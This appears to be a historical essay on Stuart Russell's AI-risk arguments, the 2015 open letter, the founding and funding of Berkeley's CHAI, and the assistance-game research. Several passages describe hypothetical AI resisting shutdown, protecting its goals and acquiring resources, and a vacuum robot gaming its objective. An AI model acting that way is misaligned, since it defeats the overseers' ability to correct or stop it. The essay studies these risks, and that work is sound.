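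Suppose a machine has 100 units of resources to divide between *x*, which its designers remembered, and *y*, which people also care about but the designers forgot. Let the real benefit to people be √*x* + √*y*. The best division is 50 units each, for a benefit of 14.14, but the machine is maximising only √*x*. A mediocre machine that gets only as far as *x* = 60 leaves people with a benefit of 14.07, so they hardly notice the mistake. A perfect optimiser sets *x* to 100, which leaves nothing for *y* and cuts the benefit to 10. If *y* is something people can't live without, such as breathable air, the loss is much worse than this formula shows.

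The designers made the same error in both cases, but it caused serious harm only with the more capable machine. This undermines the assumption that more intelligence is better. It also means that a long record of harmless mistakes with weak machines is poor evidence about strong ones.

The example works because *x* and *y* compete for the same resources. If preserving *y* took nothing away from *x*, the machine would have no reason to push *y* to zero. Russell's "often" allows for such cases. A chess program has few ways to trade away things that people value, but a machine that can act anywhere in the economy has many, because almost everything people value uses land, energy or materials that could serve other purposes.

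In the real world, people would notice *y* falling and intervene, but the machine's instrumental goals could lead it to resist. Russell's slide states that "for any primary goal or utility function" a machine improves its chances by securing its own existence, by protecting its goal from change, and by acquiring computing power, physical resources and money. The machine that calculates pi, for example, produces no more digits after someone turns it off or gives it a different job, while extra processors let it produce more. A machine that plans well enough to recognize this therefore has a reason to resist its owners and take their computers, even though it has no feelings about them or about its own survival.

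The word "any" is too strong. A machine whose task is to find the thousandth digit of pi and then stop gains very little from conquering the world, although one that had to be certain of its answer might keep checking it forever. A machine that gives little weight to the distant future has less reason to spend years accumulating resources. A program that can't represent its own off switch can't plan to protect it. Russell and his coauthors knew about at least some of these exceptions, since their research agenda of the same month proposed studying goals of limited scope and the effect of discounting the future. The claim holds for capable planners with open-ended objectives, and Russell had good reason to worry about these planners because companies would want them.

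He also considered some obvious precautions. People could seal the machine off from the world, but not completely, or it would be useless. They could restrict it to answering questions, but Russell doubted that this would remove the problem, because a superintelligent question-answerer might still need an agent inside it to decide which computations to run (the subject of his own early research). He left it as an open question whether one superintelligent machine could check the design of another before anyone switched it on, if checking a design turns out to be easier than making decisions of the same quality.

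Russell preferred to work on the objective itself, and called this aim "provably beneficial AI". In the slides, he suggested starting with inverse reinforcement learning and a cooperative version of it, which he and his students later developed into assistance games. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he admitted that putting "provably" next to "human values" was deliberately provocative. He hoped to show that a machine that got the basics right could not be very harmful, even if it misunderstood some details. He did not know whether a value function good enough for one generation of machines would remain good enough for a more intelligent one, which his own argument about extreme values made the most important question to answer.

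### His answers to the sceptics

Russell expected his colleagues to object, and he had prepared replies to several objections, most of them based on the history of another science.

He told a story from nuclear physics to those who said superintelligent AI would never happen. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell used this story in the Edge essay, in the talk and in almost everything else he wrote on the subject at the time. The essay answered the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had suggested the danger was centuries away.

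The story shows that a great expert can be confident and wrong, and that the idea he failed to foresee may come very soon. But the famous gap of less than 24 hours was only between the expert's denial and Szilard's idea in 1933. Szilard did not demonstrate the fission reaction that made the idea practical until 3 March 1939, five and a half years later. The slide blurs this by placing his memory of the 1939 experiment ("We switched everything off and went home") directly under the 1933 date, though Russell had given the right date in the Edge essay.

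Russell also chose an example in which the sceptic was wrong. He could have chosen controlled fusion, where optimists have been wrong for decades, or AI itself, whose founders expected much faster progress than they got. Rutherford's mistake counts against anyone who claims to be certain that superintelligence is impossible, which is all Russell needed, but it can't show how likely superintelligence is. A footnote to *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, quotes a newspaper report of Rutherford's speech that strengthens the comparison. In that report, Rutherford dismissed power from "these atoms", which suggests he meant the experiments he knew about. He was right that those experiments would never yield useful power. AI researchers who saw no route to superintelligence from the methods of 2015 could likewise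 have been right about those methods but wrong about the future.

Russell gave no date for human-level AI. He told Quanta Magazine in 2015 that he could see no obvious major obstacle to it once two or three more problems were solved, such as how machines could form high-level plans. When he spoke to Carroll five years later, he counted more missing breakthroughs.

Others objected that nobody can control research. Russell answered that biologists had done so at Asilomar in 1975 by restricting work on recombinant DNA. He added that the US Food and Drug Administration enforced a ban on human germline alterations, which children would inherit, and that biology had developed a pervasive culture of thinking about risk.

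This disproves the claim that scientists never restrain themselves, but it is weaker evidence that AI researchers could do the same. The biologists of 1975 restricted particular kinds of experiment that laboratories could recognise, and most of them depended on public funders who could insist on the rules. Russell himself described AI in his slides as an industrial arms race worth billions. One person can also make an agreement fail. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, despite a wide consensus against doing so. The world could absorb that breach, but if Russell was right about superintelligence, it might not survive a comparable one in AI.

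He seems to have been most irritated by the objection that he and others like him were "just Luddites". He replied that he wanted AI research to continue, with safety as an intrinsic part of the field, "just as containment is a part of fusion research". He objected to calling this work ethics, writing, "It isn't 'Ethics of AI', it's common sense!" That view probably explains why he had resisted Bryson's label in Beijing.

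The comparison with fusion is good as a point about how to organise a profession, but it is a misleading guide to what researchers will do, because fusion doesn't work without containment. If the hot plasma escapes, the reaction stops, so a fusion researcher who neglects containment has no reactor, whereas an AI researcher who neglects value alignment may have a very profitable product for years. Russell's best reply was that alignment would soon matter commercially too. He told Quanta Magazine that if a domestic robot found no food in the fridge and put the cat in the oven for the children's dinner, people would stop buying domestic robots. This gives companies a reason to prevent the failures that customers can see, but much less reason to prevent a failure that appears only when a machine is powerful enough to hide it.

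In a lecture at Cambridge that May, Russell used bridges as his analogy instead. According to Chace, a writer on AI who attended, he said that civil engineers do not divide into those who build bridges and those who make sure the bridges don't fall down. This analogy fits AI better, since an unsafe bridge can stand and carry traffic for a while. But engineers learned much of what they know from bridges that fell, and Russell was warning about a failure that people might not get to learn from.

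His final slide in Puerto Rico warned that the AI community might be "running blindfolded towards the biggest event in human history". If so, he wrote, the field needed to fundamentally change how it defined itself.

### The open letter and the research priorities

The letter that came out of the conference, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, was far milder. Russell drafted it and was the first to sign it. The signatories say that AI is making steady progress, that its benefits could be huge and that researchers should learn to avoid "potential pitfalls". They recommend more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and sum this up as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control.

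An accompanying paper gave examples of the research. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, begin with matters that few people could find alarming, such as forecasts of the labour market, privacy, and who should pay when a driverless car crashes. They divide the computer science into four problems:

- Verification asks whether the engineers built the system right, meaning that it provably meets its formal requirements.
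- Validity asks whether they built the right system. A robot vacuum cleaner that must clean up as much dirt as possible can satisfy this requirement by dumping its dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again, forever.
- Security concerns people who deliberately tamper with the system.
- Control asks whether anyone can still fix the system if its makers got it wrong.

The vacuum cleaner example from the textbook shows why proof alone is not enough. A mathematician can prove that the robot meets its requirement, but not that the requirement captures what the owner wants, because the owner's wishes have no formal definition to check it against. This is a serious difficulty for provably beneficial AI, and Russell and his coauthors stated it plainly.

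The paper discusses superhuman machines only in its long-term section, and cautiously. It argues that if there is a "non-negligible" chance that researchers will build such machines in the foreseeable future, some additional research is justified now, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. The comparison is reasonable for the modest spending the paper proposes, though insurers have records of past fires and there are no such records for superintelligence. But it can't support a fundamental change in how a field defines itself, which is more like rebuilding a house than insuring it, and a small chance of fire doesn't justify rebuilding.

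In Puerto Rico, Russell presented survival and resources as useful for any goal. The January draft of the paper introduces both points with "it has been argued". It also quotes the 2009 panel's sceptical verdict alongside the panel's support for more research. This let Russell and his coauthors present their agenda as a continuation of work that AAAI had already approved.

The caution helped attract signatures. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers as signatories on 11 January. The signatories soon included the president of AAAI and the three best-known figures in deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. When AAAI's magazine printed the letter that winter, as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the editor put the total at nearly 7,000. The institute's count,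 in its *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), eventually reached 11,251. These totals do not measure opinion among AI researchers, because artists, filmmakers and futurists also signed. The early signatories are better evidence of that opinion, since many of them were leaders in the field.

It is less clear what those leaders had agreed to. LeCun signed, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites him as an expert who considers the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe to be effectively zero. Another signatory, Oren Etzioni, soon attacked the whole idea in print. Neither man was being inconsistent, because they could sign the letter without believing in the danger. Russell had shown that eminent researchers would publicly support research on making AI beneficial, which was new and useful, but he hadn't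 shown that they accepted his reasons.

Almost immediately, on 15 January, Musk announced a $10 million donation for research of the kind the letter recommended, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. About 300 research groups had applied for funding by the end of March. That number may partly reflect academics' readiness to apply for most funding, but a young researcher could now be paid to work on the subject.

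### Who heard the argument

Most of Russell's other known audiences in early 2015 were not AI researchers. According to Robohub's *Robotics, AI in the spotlight at #WEF15 World Economic Forum* (2015), he spoke later in January at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where the audience came largely from business and government. In March he flew to San Antonio for less than 24 hours to address the American Physical Society, where he spoke to a standing-room crowd of physicists.

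Russell's Cambridge lecture of 15 May had the same title as his Puerto Rico talk. It was free and open to the public, though its subject was his own profession. In the abstract, which CSER published, he noted that some in mainstream AI dismissed the concerns, and he promised to argue that "a fundamental reorientation of the field is required". He was now giving the public, in his own name, the bolder message of his Puerto Rico slides, while his colleagues were signing the cautious version.

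In 2016 he spoke to specialists again, in a colloquium series on robust and beneficial AI that MIRI helped to run. That audience was easier than the full hall in Beijing, because people who attend such a series have usually accepted that the problem is real. The slides for Russell's *AI: The Story So Far* make much the same case in fewer steps. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar, where the participants drew up a list of principles for AI.

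In July 2015, at IJCAI in Buenos Aires, Russell and others released an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it, and Russell found that his profession would take a political position on a danger more immediate than superhuman AI. The January paper had treated such weapons as an open question, including whether anyone could define them precisely enough to ban them.

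Signing the weapons letter was a bigger commitment than signing the January letter, because it called for a government ban and the January letter called only for research. But a researcher could sign it without accepting any of the argument about superintelligence. The weapons were close to existing technology and easy to picture, and the harm came from machines doing what their owners wanted. The response to the letter is good evidence that AI researchers were willing to accept limits on some uses of their work. Chace reports that Russell had hoped for something like this. AAAI had held a debate on autonomous weapons that January, and he hoped it meant the society was becoming less opposed to ethical and political discussion in general.

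### Etzioni's poll

Many researchers remained unpersuaded. In May 2015 the technologist Ramez Naam collected some of their views in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, after noting that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates were not AI researchers. He began with Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and objected that the popular dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy". A system may be extremely good at solving problems and still do nothing until someone asks it to. Russell's doubts about question-answering machines partly answer this objection, as does the commercial demand for autonomous systems. Driverless cars and household robots, both on Russell's list of products that companies were racing to improve, are worth having only because they act without waiting for instructions.

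In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, an honour it gives to researchers with long records of achievement. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details. The survey had a single question. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when the fellows thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty replied, or 41 per cent:

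| Expected arrival of superintelligence | Fellows | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Within a decade | 0 | 0% |
| Between 10 and 25 years away | 6 | 7.5% |
| Over 25 years away | 54 | 67.5% |
| Not at any time | 20 | 25% |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He considered anything more than 25 years away to be beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that 92.5 per cent of the fellows could not be worried about superintelligence.

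Russell, one of those fellows, had answered "more than 25 years". On 2 November he and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligent AI would arrive, and had inferred from the answers what the fellows thought about a threat to humanity. By the same reasoning, they wrote, people should ignore catastrophic risks from climate change that lie more than 25 years ahead. They suggested that he could equally have announced that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable.

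Etzioni had also complained that people who warn about AI forget its benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell called this nonsense, arguing that an engineer who studies how a nuclear power station might melt down has not forgotten about cheap electricity. This comparison suits Russell's case better than the one with fusion, because a fission reactor can run profitably for years with a flaw that eventually destroys it.

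Dafoe and Russell were right about the main point, since asking people when they expect something doesn't show whether they fear it. They were less careful with their own evidence. They cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machine intelligence would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Only the second phrase meant an existential catastrophe, and only 29 of the 100 researchers had replied. The two polls hardly differed on timing. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that a fuller analysis by Dafoe and Russell had found the polls' results similar.

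Etzioni's poll is still informative about the premise Russell's argument depends on. Of the 80 fellows who replied, 60 expected superintelligence at some point, so they could not dismiss Russell on the grounds that it would never happen. The other 20 could, and they were among the most accomplished people in the field. The poll did not cover whether the 60 expected a machine's objective to go wrong, or thought anyone should work on the problem yet.

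Etzioni answered the same day. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not withdraw his interpretation of the poll, which he said had contributed "unique data" to the debate.

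## The founding and growth of the Center for Human-Compatible AI

The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) launched at Berkeley on 29 August 2016, according to CHAI's *News*. Russell had been running it for two months when he answered Etzioni that November. In 2015 he had asked other researchers only to sign a letter, but the centre let him offer some of them a doctoral place, a salary and colleagues who shared the interest.

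Russell (2020) writes in *Progress Report* that the centre aims to "reorient AI research towards provably beneficial systems". At the launch, he said that it "would probably be a disaster" for designers to specify a robot's values, and that robots should instead learn them by observing people (Popular Science, *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots That Can Learn Human Values*).

### The founding investigators

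Seven professors joined Russell at the start. Three were at Berkeley: Pieter Abbeel, whose learning algorithms had enabled helicopters to perform aerobatics; Anca Dragan, who studies how robots and people interact; and Tom Griffiths, a psychologist who builds mathematical models of human thinking. Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern were at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja were at the University of Michigan. Wellman was known for his work on game theory and automated markets, and Singh Baveja for his work on reinforcement learning.

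None of the seven had built a career on existential risk, which made them valuable to Russell. In 2016, students who wanted to work on the control problem had to worry about getting a job afterwards. At CHAI they could have a supervisor whom hiring committees already respected for other work. Wellman had edited one of the field's main journals, and Abbeel later won the 2021 ACM Prize in Computing, a leading award for mid-career computer scientists.

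Selman is the most interesting name on the list because he had co-chaired the 2009 Asilomar panel, which was very sceptical about losing control of AI. He may have joined without changing his mind, since the panel had also wanted more research on making AI systems predictable. Joining doesn't show that the others feared extinction either, since a professor who works on how robots learn what people want may simply find it a good research problem.

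### Who paid for it

Open Philanthropy, which recommends grants to the foundation Good Ventures, recommended giving the centre $5,555,550 over five years. The centre might not have existed without that grant. Open Philanthropy wrote in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) that Russell would not have planned to announce such a centre without substantial new money. He had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US military research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Most of that money was already committed or soon would be.

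The new grant came to about $1.1 million a year, but Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year.

Open Philanthropy wanted the centre to help build the field of AI safety. It expected the centre to make it much easier for curious researchers to learn about the subject and perhaps choose it as a career, and to give those already committed more time to work on it. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. Its staff had been studying how philanthropists create new academic fields and had the impression that successful efforts very often included funding new centres.

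Russell's standing was also among Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for the grant. It considered him more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any "comparably senior, mainstream academic" it knew of, and an effective communicator with a good reputation throughout the field. Berkeley staff reviewed the text before Open Philanthropy published it, so it was unlikely to contain anything unflattering. Still, Open Philanthropy gave more than $5 million partly because of this assessment, which is some of the clearest evidence that Russell's reputation among researchers had practical results.

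The grant-makers were less sure about the centre itself. They recorded a 50 per cent chance that in two years it would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of their technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation.

Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019) records another $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) records a much larger renewal in January 2021: $11,955,246 over five years to expand research and student training on the potential risks of advanced AI. Together with the earlier grant, these add up to about $17.7 million.

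This is a lot of money from one source, and it raises the suspicion that CHAI's researchers worry about what their funder wants them to worry about. Russell's history counts against this in his case. He had stated his view in Beijing three years before the first grant, and the research topics on the grant page, beginning with value alignment through inverse reinforcement learning, were close to what he had proposed in Puerto Rico. The funder chose him because he already held the view. The suspicion is harder to dismiss for a doctoral student deciding what to study, because funding a topic is meant to attract people to it. Government agencies and companies also attract students this way, but there are many of them, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to give CHAI substantial support soon.

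Dependence also left the centre vulnerable if the money stopped. The professors had university posts and could have carried on, but students, postdocs and staff would have had much less protection. Russell tried to broaden the funding. In 2016 he applied to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds much of the country's academic computer science, for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. CHAI did not hold its first government-funded workshop until October 2022, with NSF support (Russell, 2023, *Progress Report*). The workshop brought 51 people to Berkeley to draw up a research agenda for provably safe AI. It set a useful precedent, but the centre still relied on gifts.

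### A way into the subject

By September 2020 CHAI had 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, about 25 doctoral students and a staff of five. (The report that Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, published eighteen months later repeats these figures word for word, though it also announces eight new affiliates, so they are a poor guide to the centre's size in 2022.)

Russell and Dragan began teaching a graduate course called "Human-Compatible AI" in the spring of 2016, before the centre opened. Jaime Fernández Fisac, a doctoral student in robotics, became interested in the problem there, kept coming to the seminar and wrote some of the early papers on assistance games. In 2018 Russell taught a second course, on the control of artificial general intelligence, with Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had come from MIRI. In 2020 he taught a third with two philosophers and an economist,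 on how a machine might act on behalf of many people who want different things.

Students also had two weekly seminars and desks inside Berkeley's main AI laboratory, where they mixed with people who had no special interest in safety. The laboratory's admissions committee noticed that more applicants were mentioning CHAI, though the committee included several CHAI professors, who may have been more likely to notice them. A record six new doctoral students joined in the autumn of 2020.

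People could also join the centre for shorter periods as interns, mentored by its researchers. In August 2018, according to CHAI's *News RSS feed*, interns from CHAI and MIRI attended a weekend workshop on AI alignment together. Rohin Shah, a doctoral student, reached a much larger group with his weekly *Alignment Newsletter*, which had more than 1,700 subscribers by 2020 and had summarised almost 1,500 technical papers.

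The centre also held a workshop every year. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* dates the first to 5 and 6 May 2017. Attendance grew from 30 that year to 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020, when the pandemic moved the workshop online, and passed 200 in 2023. A little over half of the 2020 participants reported making significant changes to their work as a result. But CHAI chose its guests largely on the recommendation of past guests, so most of them probably already cared about the problem.

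Russell did not want the work to remain in what he called a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community", so CHAI sent most of its papers to the most selective general conferences on AI, machine learning and robotics, where reviewers had no reason to favor them. In a bolder step than the 2015 letter, the researchers were also supposed to say openly in those papers that they wanted to reduce risk, so that others would find it easier to do the same.

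Russell counted 54 papers by CHAI researchers between July 2020 and December 2021. The centre's student researchers alone published 32 in the year to April 2023. These totals include ordinary AI research as well as work on the control problem. One of the papers listed for 2021, by the doctoral student Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, introduced a large set of exam questions for language models, which AI companies later used to advertise their models' capabilities. This mixture was part of Russell's plan, because the same people had to do both kinds of work if safety was to be a normal part of AI.

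The centre was close to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find ways to do the most good and often rank AI among the greatest dangers. CHAI students and staff acted as "ambassadors" at the movement's conferences, and one student volunteered for its careers charity, 80,000 Hours. A research engineer who joined later had become interested in AI safety by reading the charity's guide. Russell sat on the advisory board of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A sceptic in the field could fairly ask whether CHAI was persuading AI researchers or giving Berkeley affiliations to people already persuaded elsewhere.

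It did some of both, and the second had some value. Researchers at MIRI had conjectured that two programs with limited computing power could come to cooperate if each was transparent to the other, but they had struggled to state the result rigorously enough for peer review. Critch began a proof there, completed peer review while at CHAI, and published it in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. Mathematicians could then check the argument whatever its origin. But peer review can't correct for who chooses to enter a field. If nearly everyone who studies a danger was already convinced of it, they may be slow to notice reasons to think it is smaller. CHAI invited outside speakers and took on affiliates who work on fairness and inequality, which should help a little.

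### Where its people went

Shah began his doctorate in programming languages and moved to CHAI in 2017 after becoming convinced that safe AI mattered. In September 2026, CHAI's *Our People* listed him as a research scientist on safety at Google DeepMind. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Lawrence Chan is at METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Sam Toyer is on OpenAI's model safety team. Fisac is an assistant professor at Princeton.

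Adam Gleave, who finished his doctorate in 2023, founded the research organisation FAR.AI. It brought more than 150 experts to a conference on AI policy in Washington in 2025, and its page *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) shows that it was still active the following year.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author on the first papers about assistance games, became an assistant professor at MIT in 2021. Russell believed that Hadfield-Menell was the first person hired to the faculty of a major university after giving a job talk mainly about misaligned AI and the alternative to the standard model. If so, his hiring is better evidence that the subject had become respectable than guests attending workshops, because a hiring committee commits a permanent position that it could have offered to someone else. But this was only one appointment, and he had also published widely.

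CHAI does not always keep its alumni list current. It lists Rosie Campbell, its former assistant director, as managing director of Eleos AI Research, but in the biography just below describes her as still working at OpenAI. The list still gives a rough idea of where people go. Of the 22 alumni on it, seven are at Google, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta, seven are at universities, and five are at organisations concerned with AI safety.

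The seven working in companies pose a difficulty for Russell. He feared what such companies might eventually build, and their products helped make his warning urgent, but his centre had trained some of their staff. Respected safety researchers may make it easier for a company to recruit, reassure governments and keep building. Russell's 2020 report quotes Paul Berg, an organiser of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, who urged scientists in public institutions to work out regulation with the public early. Berg thought that once corporate scientists dominate the research, "it will simply be too late."

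Russell had always said that the people who build AI should make it safe. Someone on a company's safety team might be able to change the design of a commercial model, which nobody at a university can do. The boundary between universities and companies was never sharp, since Abbeel was working at OpenAI during CHAI's first year. Russell also accepted that AI researchers would probably not give up the standard model without convincing evidence that something else worked in practice, which companies are well placed to produce.

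That reply is a convincing defence of putting careful people where the decisions are made, but a weaker one of CHAI's aim of replacing the usual way of building AI. A graduate who joins a company to make large language models safer has to start from systems that, as Russell complained in 2023, work "according to unknown principles". The graduate may well reduce the danger, but probably by improving the kind of machine that Russell wanted the field to abandon.

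### The centre in 2025 and 2026

Russell still directs CHAI, and six of the seven founding investigators remain on its faculty list. Two newer members, Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, work largely on health and inequality. Jonathan Stray, a former journalist, leads work on recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media. Among Russell's postdocs, Ben Plaut studies how AI systems behave in unfamiliar situations, and Michael Cohen has worked on rules to stop governments and companies from building machines that could escape control. In late 2025 CHAI was still featuring workshop papers by its postdocs and students from the main machine-learning and language conferences. One from 2024 was about whether a mentor's help can stop a machine from pursuing the wrong goal.

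The tenth annual workshop took place from 4 to 7 June 2026 at Asilomar, where the 2009 panel had met. CHAI planned for about 250 invited researchers, practitioners and policymakers, according to *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. This helps company employees speak frankly, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to learn what they think. *CHAI 2026 Workshop Open Call for Posters* invited anyone to submit a proposal for the poster session.

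There are no comparable recent figures for students, papers or spending. The only annual report on the menu of the center's website in 2026 covered the year to May 2023. The five-year term of the last large grant ended around the start of 2026.

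## The technical programme: machines that are unsure what people want

Until 2016 Russell and his colleagues had mostly argued in essays, talks and slides. If someone claimed that a machine would never resist shutdown unless a programmer gave it a survival instinct, Russell could only assert the opposite. Then he and three Berkeley colleagues, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, wrote two papers that treated the dispute mathematically. They defined what it means for a machine to help a person whose wishes it does not know, and worked out when such a machine would let that person switch it off.

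Other researchers could now check the theorems, extend them or find counterexamples without first deciding whether AI might end the human race, and doctoral students could publish the results. The papers appeared at NeurIPS and IJCAI, two of the field's main conferences. Russell's proposal was much easier to attack than his warning had been because it relied on exact assumptions, and critics soon answered with mathematics of their own.

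### Three principles

In *Human Compatible*, Russell sums up the programme in three principles for the people who design machines:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine does not know for certain what people prefer.
3. Whatever the machine learns about people's preferences comes, in the end, from their behaviour.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean how a person would rank complete futures, including gambles between them, so a wish to stay alive counts even if the person never mentions it. He defines behaviour just as broadly, to include choices, commands, requests, permissions, the things people make and their failures to act. The driverless taxi should treat its passenger's instruction as evidence that she is in a hurry, but must still consider what else she might care about.

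Russell's whole programme depends on machines being able to find out more about what people want before they act, for example by asking. Uncertainty about the objective can then change what a machine does. AI researchers had a good mathematical reason for ignoring that uncertainty, but it applies only when the machine can't find out more. Suppose such a machine gives an action a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. It will choose exactly as it would if the action were certainly worth the average, which is 2.

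### The assistance game

Russell's earlier method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers what an agent wants from how it behaves. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains why a robot should not adopt the reward function it infers from watching people. If a robot learns that someone wants coffee in the morning and adopts her reward function, it will want coffee for itself, which doesn't help her. The designers can fix this by giving the robot the objective of maximising her reward, whatever that is.

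The assumption that the robot is watching someone do a job efficiently is harder to fix. A person teaching a robot to make coffee would do it inefficiently. She would show it where the spare coffee is, explain what happens if the pot stays on the hot plate too long, and let it make a few undrinkable cups.

They therefore proposed a game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) and which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot. At each step both see the state of the world, *s*, and each chooses an action. The next state depends, with some randomness, on the current state and the two actions. Both players then receive the same reward,

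R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ),

where *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are their actions and θ is a parameter that stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start. The robot has only a prior, meaning a probability for each possible θ, which it revises as it watches her. Both try to maximise the expected total of the rewards, possibly with a discount on later ones.

The human and the robot share a reward, and the robot will earn more of it if it knows what she wants. Both gain when she teaches it, so nobody has to program the robot to learn or tell the human to teach. Alan Fern and others had already studied assistants that must guess a hidden goal, but they modelled the human as part of the environment, which leaves her no reason to teach.

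Games in which the players have different information are usually extremely hard to solve, because each player has to consider everything the other might have seen. The assistance game is easier because θ is the only thing the players don't both know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who does not know θ. Before each move, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule for what to do under every possible θ. The coordinator then watches what the human does and revises the probability of each θ.

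This turns a two-player game into a planning problem for one decision-maker with incomplete information, known as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The number of hidden states is only the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible θs. The reduction also means that the robot can play optimally by tracking just the current state and its current beliefs about θ, rather than the whole history.

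The problem can still be enormous because the number of rule books grows exponentially with the number of possible θs. With three human actions and 20 possible θs, the coordinator has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, rule books to choose from at every step. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. They also relaxed the assumption that she is perfectly rational.

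A more basic difficulty is that the solution is a joint plan, which the two players would have to agree on before the human learned θ, and nobody can program the human to follow her half. The four Berkeley researchers admitted this and left the question of how the two players would come to understand each other to future research.

### Why an expert can be a poor teacher

Their example shows what can go wrong when a robot expects expert behaviour. A person and a robot make office supplies. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot knows only that θ is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

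If θ is 0.49, she likes staples very slightly better. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is now 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she had made one of each, she would have lost 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot would have concluded that she liked both equally and made 50 of each, worth 50.

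She therefore does better by making one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). A robot that expects people to behave like experts gives them a reason to stop doing so, which undermines its assumption.

Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors tested the idea in a simulation. A human steered a robot around a grid in which some places were more rewarding than others, and the robot then had to act alone from a random starting point. They compared two kinds of demonstration on 500 random sets of preferences. In the "expert" version, the human collected as much reward as possible. In the "instructive" version, she gave up some reward to show the robot what mattered. In one example, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else, while the instructive path passed through both good areas.

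The instructive demonstrations did better on every measure, including regret, the reward the robot loses by acting on inferred preferences instead of the true ones. The robot learned best when it expected the human to be fairly but not perfectly rational. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfection, it predicted the same path for too many different preferences.

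No real people took part in the experiment. It shows that teaching helps a robot that uses this learning algorithm, but it does not show that ordinary people teach this way or that a robot can tell when they are teaching. A robot that mistakes ordinary behaviour for a lesson could learn the wrong thing.

### The off-switch game

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Russell's usual reply is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, so a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from turning it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines this problem in about the smallest model that can represent it.

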